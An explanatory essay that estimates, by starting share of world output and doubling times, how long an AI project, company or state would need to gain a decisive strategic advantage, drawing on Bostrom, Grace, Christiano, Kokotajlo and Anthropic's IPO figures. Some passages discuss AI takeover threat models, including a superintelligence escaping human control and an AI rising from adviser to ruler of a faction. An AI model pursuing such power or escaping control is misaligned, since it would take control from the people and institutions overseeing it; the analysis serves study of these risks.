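# Decisive strategic advantage: how long an AI project would need to outgrow the world, by starting size

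## What is a decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the entire world. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether one artificial intelligence (AI) project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. His definition, now the usual one, is that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the same definition.

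The threshold is high and changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take far more than the power to destroy, because a ruler of the world may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A state that can burn down its rivals' cities falls far short of this if they can do the same to it. The words "other advantages" also allow for means besides weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether a national project could achieve domination through propaganda and very strong persuasion, without cyberattacks or economic power.

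*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, uses a stricter definition than Bostrom's, in which the holder can get its way across all levers of power and can keep that position indefinitely. Bostrom doesn't specify how long the advantage must last, so a four-year monopoly could meet his definition but not the stricter one. The choice of definition therefore matters when estimating the date at which a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

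The idea is now important in arguments over AI strategy. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into camps, one of which, the "dominance doctrine", rests on the claim that the first actor to create superintelligence (AI that far outstrips people at almost everything) will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry about how the belief affects states that hold it, whether or not it is true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the think tank RAND, list the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage among the drivers of an all-out race.

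Many people doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is attainable. Patell and Guest call it "not at all clear", partly because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that a state with human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and could fail to do so.

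### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom distinguishes between a project gaining a decisive strategic advantage and the project then using it to form what he calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines that term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could block any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. In the later book, he stresses that it would be strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

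Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code that spreads everywhere and provides for its own enforcement. Some of these could arise without anyone ever having a decisive strategic advantage. For example, states might agree to a world authority after a catastrophe, much as they created the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. A decisive strategic advantage also doesn't guarantee a singleton, because its holder may choose not to use it.

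The usual historical example is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. Readers debated it in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a post summarising a chapter of Bostrom's book for an online reading group. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States may have been able to dominate the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own. Another reader was unconvinced, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can settle the point, but if the advantage existed, the United States chose not to use it. Grace's reply is the most relevant to starting size, since she noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group would have found the same route very hard.

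Whether the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would use it depends partly on its willingness to take risks. A government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world hegemony or its own destruction, but an AI system with no aversion to risk might accept. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks, for reasons like this, that a superintelligence with such an advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton.

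Patell and Guest base their proposal on the difference between having a decisive strategic advantage and using it. They want the United States to commit credibly not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could easily do so. They acknowledge that penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously richer, and that the officials who make a promise may have left office or changed their minds by the time it matters. Rivals therefore have reason to react before the advantage is used, and perhaps before it exists.

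### Powerful AI and a powerful actor

Grace argues that a very capable AI does not by itself give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. The running copies of one AI program might together produce more than all of humanity, but if a thousand firms, ministries and individuals each direct their own copies towards their own ends, no single party gains the power to dominate. The copies are not what Grace calls a strategic unit. She adds that this is the usual outcome for new technologies. Electric motors, for example, do a large share of the world's physical work without giving any one party control of the world.

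A decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on how much capability a single decision-maker controls, rather than on total capability. Bostrom also distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. A handful of officials might control a state programme that employs tens of thousands of engineers, while an open-source project with a small core team might leave control with anyone who downloads the result. Bostrom thinks the successful project could be quite small if most of the necessary insights are already public, and that the authorities would find it hard to detect a small project built for secrecy from the outset.

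Grace also separates the people who decide for the project from the people who decide for the AI systems it makes. A company might sell its AI to all sorts of organisations, with each version modified to pursue the buyer's goals. In one sense that company's AI would have taken over the world, but in practice the systems would be acting on behalf of much of society.

The United States and an American AI company are separate candidates when counting resources, but the political distinction is less clear. The government buys from American AI companies and might draw closer to them, and foreign observers may assume ties that do not exist. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who read the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. It is also possible that no human controls the project. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence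 that escaped human control could itself become dominant. "Project" therefore has to cover any actor whose resources are under unified control: a laboratory, a company, a state, an alliance that holds together, or an AI system acting for itself.

### Shares, output, capital and doublings

A project might reach dominance by force, with few resources of its own. Readers of Grace's post argued over the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Disease and large numbers of local allies helped the Spanish a great deal, although the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. The other route is growth. Forethought considers a country that gains a decisive strategic advantage by becoming far richer than everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Starting size matters a great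 deal on this route, because a smaller project has further to go to outgrow the world.

Resources come in two forms, output and capital. Output is the flow of goods and services that an economy produces in a year, which gross domestic product (GDP) measures. Capital is the stock of factories, machines, power stations and computer chips that exist at a given moment and make the output possible. A project's share is the fraction of the world total that it controls, in either form, and the two fractions can differ. A firm that owns many new chips but sells little so far has a larger share of capital than of output. A company's revenue overstates its part in GDP because revenue includes the cost of whatever the company bought from others. Its stock-market value is the price that investors put on its future profits, so it measures neither output nor capital.

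Money also measures some resources badly. If a project consumes most of what it makes, its growth may hardly show in the outside world's accounts, and one of Grace's readers compared a superintelligence to a large island with busy internal trade for this reason. Price changes can also distort the measure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that if one kind of research capacity suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, its owner's share would jump without the owner building anything, though he did not think this likely.

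This kind of growth compounds, as savings do. An account that pays 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years if the interest stays in. A saver who starts with £1,000 has about £2,000 after ten years, £4,000 after twenty and £8,000 after thirty. Her neighbour, who starts with £100,000 at the same rate, has about £800,000 after thirty years. The gap in pounds has grown eightfold, but her share of their combined savings is still just under 1 per cent. If her money doubled every year while his still took ten years to double, she would overtake him during the eighth year.

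Forethought estimates that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. If American output is eight times British output and both grow exponentially, with the same constant doubling time, the ratio stays at eight. A project gains share only if it doubles faster than the rest of the world, and it reaches parity when it controls as much as everyone else combined.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) applies Bostrom's idea to economics. It models a leader and a follower, and counts the advantage as decisive once the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's and the gap is still widening, so a large but shrinking lead does not qualify. The model tracks income but not military power, as the author's summary of the same name makes clear, so even a hundredfold gap is not yet world domination in Bostrom's sense.

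Grace asked her readers why anyone should expect intelligence to grow differently from invested money, which also produces more of itself but grows at a fairly steady pace. One answer was that a mind that improves its own design has found an entirely new kind of investment, and that modern growth, though it looks steady to us, would look explosive to anyone from before the modern economy. Another reader noted that consumption slows the growth of wealth, because people who get richer also consume more and cannot reinvest what they consume.

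Two hypothetical processes might drastically shorten doubling times. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which then do the same faster (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*). In an industrial explosion, robot factories build more and better robot factories (Davidson and Hadshar, *The industrial explosion*). Either might make growth superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

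How much an AI project would have to grow to match the rest of the world depends on its starting size. Christiano gives the example of a team with a budget of $1 billion. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the team would have to multiply its resources by about a hundred thousand, even if the rest of the world did not grow. Under the same assumption, a state with a quarter of world output, which is roughly Forethought's figure for the United States, would have to triple its resources.

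On those figures the state is far closer, but they overstate its position. The team can direct its whole billion dollars from the first day, while a country's quarter of world output belongs to millions of households and firms that compete with one another and sell to foreigners. By Grace's test, the country is not a strategic unit until somebody can direct it as one. Forethought similarly observes that the United States is not currently coordinated enough to pursue economic dominance as a single aim. It suggests that one way this might change is a coup by a small group that uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy.

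## How many doublings does each starting size need?

Christiano's billion-dollar team needs about seventeen doublings to match the rest of the world, while a state with a quarter of world output needs between one and two. The gap between them looks smaller in doublings than in absolute size. How long the team's extra fifteen doublings would take depends on how fast the team and everyone else grow.

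### Counting the doublings

Suppose the world produces 100 units a year, 1 from the project and 99 from everyone else, and that everyone else's output stays constant. The project would produce 64 units after six doublings and 128 after seven, so it would match everyone else's output after about 6.6 doublings.

The same reasoning works for any starting share. If the project's share is s, everyone else has 1 − s, and after n doublings the project has s × 2ⁿ. Parity comes when these two amounts are equal, so:

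n = log₂((1 − s) / s)

The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log₂, is how many times 1 has to double to reach that number. For example, log₂ 8 is 3. If a project starts with 25 per cent, everyone else has three times as much, and log₂ 3 is about 1.6.

A project with 99 per cent of the total has 99 times as much as everyone else combined. Growing from parity to that share takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6, more doublings, whatever size the project started at.

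| Starting share | Doublings to parity | Doublings to a 99% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 23.2 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 6.6 |

A project that starts with 0.001 per cent of the world's resources needs more than ten times as many doublings to reach parity as one that starts with 25 per cent, but less than three times as many to reach 99 per cent. The higher target narrows the relative gap, although the difference is still fifteen doublings. Parity is only a convenient marker, since a project might dominate with less than half of the world's resources or fail to dominate with more.

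The formula assumes that the project creates new resources and takes none from others. If it bought or seized existing resources instead, everyone else's total would fall as its own rose, and it would need log₂(0.5/s) doublings to hold half. That is exactly 1 doubling for a project that starts with 25 per cent and 15.6 for one that starts with 0.001 per cent. Acquiring resources this way might be faster than creating them, but it never reduces the number of doublings by more than one.

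Christiano wrote in Grace's post that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which is 13.3 doublings. On today's figures, that would bring the team to $10 trillion a year, about 7 per cent of the enlarged world total and still 3.7 doublings short of parity. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that this would be only a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a sudden change in prices was unlikely. In his example, such a change would take a company from 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to 90 per cent, or about 16.5 doublings.

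### From doublings to years

A project that doubles every Tp years completes 1/Tp doublings a year. If everyone else doubles every Tr years, they complete 1/Tr doublings a year, and the project gains on them only by the difference. The time to parity is therefore:

t = n / (1/Tp − 1/Tr)

At its current growth rate, the rest of the world hardly affects the result of this formula. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts world growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). An economy that grows 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, so it completes about 0.04 doublings a year. A project that doubled every year would lose very little of its progress to the rest of the world's growth.

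The table assumes, as a round figure, that the project doubles every year. If others also have AI industries that double every two years, the project gains on them half as fast, and every wait roughly doubles.

| Starting share | Years to parity if others grow 3% a year | Years to parity if others double every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 17.3 | 33.2 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 19.9 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 13.3 |
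| 10% | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Faster growth elsewhere lengthens the wait by the same proportion in every row, which adds sixteen years for the project starting with 0.001 per cent and a year and a half for the one starting with 25 per cent. The waits also become very long as the two growth rates approach each other. If the project doubles every year and everyone else doubles every fifteen months, the smaller project needs 83 years and the larger one about eight. If the project and everyone else double equally fast, the project never reaches parity.

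Grace gives a reason to take the less favourable cases seriously. Bostrom's "crossover" is the moment when an AI system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do. Grace points out that before then, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. A project might therefore gain little on the rest of the world during its early doublings.

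Applying the same formula to existing countries shows that ordinary differences in growth are far too small to produce dominance within a few decades. The IMF expects the American economy to grow 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027, slower than the world as a whole. At those rates the United States would lose share and never match everyone else combined. The IMF expects China to grow 4.5 per cent in 2026 and 4.0 per cent in 2027. Even if China kept growing at 4.5 per cent and the world average stayed at 3.1 per cent, China would need roughly a century to match everyone else combined.

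### If the doublings get shorter

Growth might also speed up. Suppose a project's first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The second takes 0.8 years and the third 0.64 years. The time for n doublings is close to 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) years.

If nobody else grows, the project starting with 25 per cent reaches parity after about 1.5 years, and the project starting with 0.001 per cent after about 4.9. With steady yearly doublings, they would have needed 1.6 and 16.6 years. Acceleration hardly helps the larger project, because it reaches parity before its growth has sped up much, but it cuts the smaller project's time by more than two thirds. By its seventeenth doubling, the smaller project would be doubling about every ten days.

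The gap narrows further if the target is a 99 per cent share. The large starter needs about 4.2 years and the small one about 5.0, so starting 25,000 times larger saves less than ten months.

These results depend heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten, which nobody has measured. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, rather than 20 per cent less, the small starter would need about 8.3 years, while the large one would still need about 1.5. The doubling time also has to stop falling at some point, because otherwise the project would complete infinitely many doublings within five years, which is physically impossible. If the doubling time never fell below three months, the small starter would need about 6.4 years instead of 4.9, and the large starter's time would not change. Only the small project depends on very fast growth late in the process, where the physical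 limits are hardest to predict.

The example also assumes that both projects grow at the same rate. In some models an actor grows faster as it gets larger, which gives the larger starter a further advantage that this calculation leaves out. Each figure also describes one project growing alone. A company with 0.001 per cent and a country with 25 per cent could not start on the same day and both outgrow everyone else.

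### How much does a small start matter?

A project that starts a thousand times smaller needs only about ten more doublings, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. In this sense, starting size matters weakly. A laboratory that tripled its budget before its fast growth began would need about 1.6 fewer doublings. If a small project needs sixteen doublings, cutting its doubling time by a tenth would save about as much time.

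But ten extra doublings can still make the wait many times longer, because a project that starts large needs so few. At the same steady speed, a project that starts with 0.03 per cent takes almost ten times as long as one that starts with 30 per cent, because it needs 11.7 doublings rather than 1.2. Going from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent is also a thousandfold reduction, but it makes the wait only 2.5 times as long, because a project with 1 per cent already needs many doublings. One of Grace's readers argued informally that the closer an actor is to half of the economy, the easier it is to reach 51 per cent.

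How much starting size matters depends on how long the project can stay faster than everyone else, and by how much. Suppose it doubles every year for five years while others grow 3 per cent a year, and then loses its advantage. It gains about 4.8 doublings on them, which is enough to reach parity only if it started with at least 3.5 per cent of the world. Only large countries are that big, and no private laboratory is anywhere near that size. If the project doubled four times as fast, every three months, it would gain almost twenty doublings over the same five years. Even the team with a billion dollars would then reach parity, so starting size would rule out hardly anyone.

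### Where today's actors stand

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking based on the IMF's October forecasts, puts world output for 2026 at $128 trillion, with $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China. Globes' *IMF to rank Israel as world’s 25th biggest economy* (2026) gives about $747 billion for Israel, which has a large technology sector but a small population.

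Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently published detailed finances because it is preparing to go public. Its revenue run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and about $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. A run rate is what a company would earn in a year if its recent sales continued unchanged, usually calculated by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. Anthropic's actual revenue over the twelve months to September was only about $35 billion, because sales were much lower early in that period.

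The table compares these figures with world output. The last column assumes that the actor doubles every year and everyone else grows 3 per cent a year.

| Actor | Yearly figure | Share of world output | Doublings to parity | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.64 trillion | 25.5% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| China | $21.55 trillion | 16.8% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Israel | $747 billion | 0.6% | 7.4 | 7.7 |
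| Anthropic, run rate | $81 billion | 0.06% | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| Anthropic, last twelve months | $35 billion | 0.03% | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Christiano's hypothetical team | $1 billion | 0.0008% | 17.0 | 17.7 |

Using Anthropic's run rate instead of its actual revenue changes the starting share by more than a factor of two, but changes the number of doublings needed by only 1.2. Similarly, OpenAI would need twice Anthropic's revenue to be one doubling closer to parity than Anthropic.

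These figures aren't equally reliable. The GDP numbers are forecasts made before the year ended, and they depend on exchange rates. Globes notes that Israel rose in the ranking partly because its currency strengthened, and that it falls from 25th to 50th place after adjusting for price differences between countries. Anthropic's run rate is the company's own unaudited calculation. American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares, so auditors should have checked Anthropic's totals for 2023 to 2025. The rules let companies present part-year results without a full audit, so its quarterly figures for 2026 deserve more caution.

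The rows for countries also depend on the assumption that somebody can direct the whole economy. If the American government could direct only a fifth of national output towards growth, its starting share would be about 5 per cent and it would need 4.2 doublings instead of 1.5. That is still more than six fewer than Anthropic would need.

### Why revenue overstates what a company controls

A large part of Anthropic's revenue goes to suppliers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and spending of $8.9 billion on compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) and related infrastructure. If all of that spending went to outside suppliers, Anthropic's own contribution to output was at most 45 per cent of its revenue. The same fraction of the $81 billion run rate is about $37 billion,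 which raises the number of doublings needed from 10.6 to 11.8.

Anthropic has also promised much of its future revenue to suppliers. Its commitments total $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Many of these payments extend as far as 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, which is almost exactly the company's run rate when that year began.

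The count is higher still when measured by capital rather than sales. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had total assets of $147.4 billion at the end of June, including $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That left at most $15.7 billion for machines, buildings and everything else. Forethought puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at around $400 trillion, so Anthropic owned no more than 0.004 per cent of it and would need at least 14.6 doublings to match the rest. Spending all its cash on machines at current prices would reduce that to about 11.4. Both figures are several doublings higher than the one for a small country's output.

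The large technology companies start closer to parity with the rest of the world than the laboratories do, because they own much of the equipment that the laboratories rent. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources", many of which run their own data centres and design or make their own chips. As an upper-end case, Forethought considers a hypothetical company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, which is more than the United States government spends on physical capital in a year. The company would need nine doublings, to $512 trillion, to pass the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of a per cent of world output would need about as many.

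Market value is an even worse guide to starting size. Observer reports that Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of its price range, while earlier reports had suggested $2 trillion. By that measure, the company would need about one more doubling than it did a few weeks earlier, even though it hadn't lost any chips, staff or customers.

### How fast revenue has doubled, and why the trend misleads

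Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express. The quarterly figures for 2026 are from the same outlet's account of the revised prospectus, and the comparison with the third quarter of 2025 is from The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The doubling times below are calculated from these figures and the two run rates.

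| Period | Change in revenue | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | $41 million to $386 million | 3.7 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | $386 million to $4.59 billion | 3.4 months |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion | 3.3 months |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion | 2.3 months |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion | 5.4 months |
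| End of September to end of October 2026 (run rate) | $71 billion to $81 billion | 5.3 months |

Anthropic's run rate in October 2026 was about eleven doublings above its 2023 revenue. It needs 10.6 more to match the output of the rest of the world, so counted in doublings it is about halfway there. The remaining doublings would take just under three years at its average pace over the past year, and nearly five at its latest pace.

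Those dates are unreliable because the latest figures already show a sharp slowdown. The year-on-year comparison hides it, since a company's revenue can be twelve times what it was a year earlier even though its doubling time has more than doubled since the spring. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its growth rate could decline (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026). A gradual slowdown has a large effect over so many doublings. If the next doubling took 5.4 months and each later one took 20 per cent longer than the one before, Anthropic would need more than thirteen years.

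There is also good reason to expect Anthropic's growth to slow. A company with $41 million in sales can grow tenfold by finding a few hundred large customers, but Anthropic already has many of the biggest. According to Khaleej Times, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. Further growth increasingly has to come from smaller customers or from existing customers who spend more.

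It also needs equipment that other companies make. Financial Express notes that most of the world's capacity to manufacture advanced chips is in Taiwan, and that Anthropic doesn't expect new factories elsewhere to reduce this dependence much in the foreseeable future. Sales can double in three months when demand is strong and there is spare capacity to rent, but chip factories and power stations take far longer to build. A doubling time measured while a company is taking a larger share of existing equipment is therefore a poor guide to how fast the total supply of equipment can grow.

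Anthropic relies on outside investors, rather than a surplus, to keep growing. It expects about $84.6 billion from its share sale and a linked private investment, according to Observer. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the return to losses alongside the slower growth. The company's net losses are far larger, but most of them are accounting charges caused by the increase in its valuation, so they are a poor guide to how the business is doing. Outside funding lets a project grow faster than its profits allow, but only while investors expect to be repaid.

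Above all, customers pay for AI out of their own budgets. If the rest of the world's economy did not grow, they would run out of money to spend on AI long before Anthropic's sales reached half of world output. To reach that share through sales, Anthropic would need its customers to become much richer, but then the rest of the world would be growing quickly too, and the time formula would give a longer wait. Alternatively, the company could stop depending on sales and use its AI to build things it keeps, such as robots, factories and power stations. Revenue growth is not evidence of how quickly it could do that.

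## How large a share of the world is enough?

A project at parity could probably win by brute force, because it could build more weapons than all its opponents together. It wouldn't need a superweapon, unusual powers of persuasion or an enemy with a hidden weakness. On those cautious assumptions, half of the world's resources is a rough upper bound on what domination takes, and any special advantage lowers it. Nuclear weapons and the difficulty of ruling hostile territory might raise it. A lower bound is much harder to find because nobody has ever taken over the world.

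### If armies are what count

A reader of Grace's post, diegocaleiro, objected that a project could dominate the world by controlling a narrow part of the economy, such as the armies of all northern-hemisphere countries. World military spending was only 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2025, or $2,887 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

Suppose a project could dominate once its yearly output matched that sum, and that it could spend everything on arms.

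| Actor | Yearly figure | Doublings to parity | Doublings to match world military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's hypothetical team | $1 billion | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic, run rate | $81 billion | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| Israel | $747 billion | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| China | $21.55 trillion | 2.3 | 0 |
| United States | $32.64 trillion | 1.5 | 0 |

The lower target saves about 5.5 doublings for every actor that starts below it. If the team doubled every year and military spending elsewhere grew 3 per cent a year, it would need 12 years instead of 17.7. The United States saves only 1.5 doublings, because that was all it needed to reach the higher target. It already accounts for a third of world military spending, and it could match the other two-thirds without economic growth by raising its defence spending from 3.1 per cent of output to about 6 per cent, which is less than the 7.5 per cent Russia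 spends.

This example makes the project's task look easier than it would be. One year's spending buys only a fraction of the ships, aircraft and missiles that armed forces have accumulated over decades, and other countries would probably respond. Ukraine raised its military spending from 3.7 per cent of its output in 2016 to 40 per cent in 2025, by SIPRI's estimates. If every country spent that share, world military spending would be sixteen times as high and the small starters would need four more doublings, which would reduce the saving to about 1.5 doublings. Once everyone has mobilised, military strength roughly follows output, so parity becomes the relevant target again. A military shortcut therefore helps most if the project can use it before others rearm.

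Diegocaleiro also suggested that a project could eventually own most of the world's resources if it stole them faster than the world economy created them. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which needs heavy investment in people and equipment. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He acknowledged that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

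### Conquest with a few hundred soldiers

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small force can take over a large region without first outgrowing it.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage, fought his way out of the city when its people rebelled, and came back for a final assault in May 1521. By then he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

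Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush, and the Spanish then ruled through puppets while they put down rebellions. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several of his battles the enemy had more cannons.

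Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology was only a little better than their opponents'. He guesses that experience explains the rest of their success. The Spanish and Portuguese had done this before, so they were better at judging when to bargain and when they could get away with breaking their word. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might similarly start as an adviser to one human faction and end up in charge of it.

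Local allies made up about 98 per cent of Cortés's army, by Kokotajlo's estimate. If they count as part of his force, it grew at least 160-fold in two years, doubling every three to four months. That is faster than any economy has ever grown, and the growth came from alliances rather than production.

But the allies also weaken the precedent, because by the final assault Cortés's side may have been about as large as the enemy's. The case is therefore better evidence that a conqueror can start small than that a small share can win the deciding battle. Cortés also did not fully control his coalition. His allies had their own grievances against the Aztecs, and some city-states joined him and then left. The Spanish asserted their rule over these allies only later, in breach of treaties they had signed.

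Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer much of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

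Kokotajlo replied that disease can't have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90 per cent. Invaders who seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times their size would then have beaten one at least 1,000 times their size, which is still about ten doublings. Barnett objected that when nine people in ten die, the chain of command collapses and hardly any organised strength remains. Another commenter summarised Barnett's view as a loss of 99.9 per cent or more, which Barnett called fair. On that figure, the opponent was at most ten times as strong as the invaders, a gap of only about 3.3 doublings.

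The timing in Mexico gives Kokotajlo some support, because smallpox arrived after Cortés had seized the emperor and found his main allies, but before he won. Plague played no part in Afonso's victories, but Barnett noted that Afonso mostly took trading ports rather than whole civilisations. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests may need a time of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the period.

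Even on his reading, the conquerors took regions whose people had never met them and badly misjudged them. Governments today know who the leading AI developers are and have some idea of what they are building.

### The American monopoly after 1945

The United States had a far larger starting share in 1945 than any conquistador, and it was the only country with an atomic bomb. A participant in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have prevented the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann strongly supported a preventive war. According to Dialogue Review, people at the time seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then threatening a first strike.

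The American nuclear monopoly was weaker in practice than it sounds. The United States used both of its finished bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the core of a third was on the way, according to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*. For several years afterwards the air force had few bombs and no clear doctrine for using them, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Dozens of early fission bombs would have done terrible damage, but they might not have defeated the Soviet army in Europe.

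A victory would also have had to last. One of Grace's readers thought the United States would have found it very hard to keep its domination, since it would have had to spend decades stopping Britain, China, India and everyone else from building bombs. But if no government could oppose it, the United States could have sent inspectors anywhere without occupying every city, which would have made a secret bomb programme much harder to run.

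Another participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that the United States held back because killing millions of people in a war that nobody could call self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. The participant concludes that what counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on the holder's values. If so, there is no single threshold, and the same bombs and share of world output might be enough for a ruthless actor but useless to one that refuses to kill on that scale.

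### Why a majority might not be enough

*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026), a report from the Stimson Center think tank, rejects the claim that a larger or more advanced nuclear arsenal lets a state force other nuclear powers to give way. Deterrence depends very little on relative wealth, since a country needs only enough warheads that some would survive an attack and could be used to hit back. SIPRI's figures imply that Russia has about 2 per cent of world output, yet its arsenal could destroy American cities. A project with 90 per cent of world output would face the same threat unless it could find and destroy the warheads before launch or shoot them down. More money would help with that, but it might also take a technical breakthrough, which ordinary growth doesn't guarantee.

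Conventional forces also give reasons for doubt. NATO's 32 members accounted for 55 per cent of world military spending in 2025, according to SIPRI, but they don't dominate the world. This isn't a clean test, because they have separate governments. Russia outspent Ukraine by more than two to one that year and was still fighting a war of attrition. The true gap was smaller, because SIPRI counts financial military aid to Ukraine in the donors' budgets, but defenders can hold out against a much richer attacker.

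If domination took three times the resources of everyone else combined, a project would need 1.6 more doublings than it needs for parity, and if it took ten times, 3.3 more. A threefold margin would lengthen the billion-dollar team's task by less than a tenth, from 17.0 doublings to 18.6, but would roughly double the American task, from 1.5 to 3.1. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore matters most for actors that are already large.

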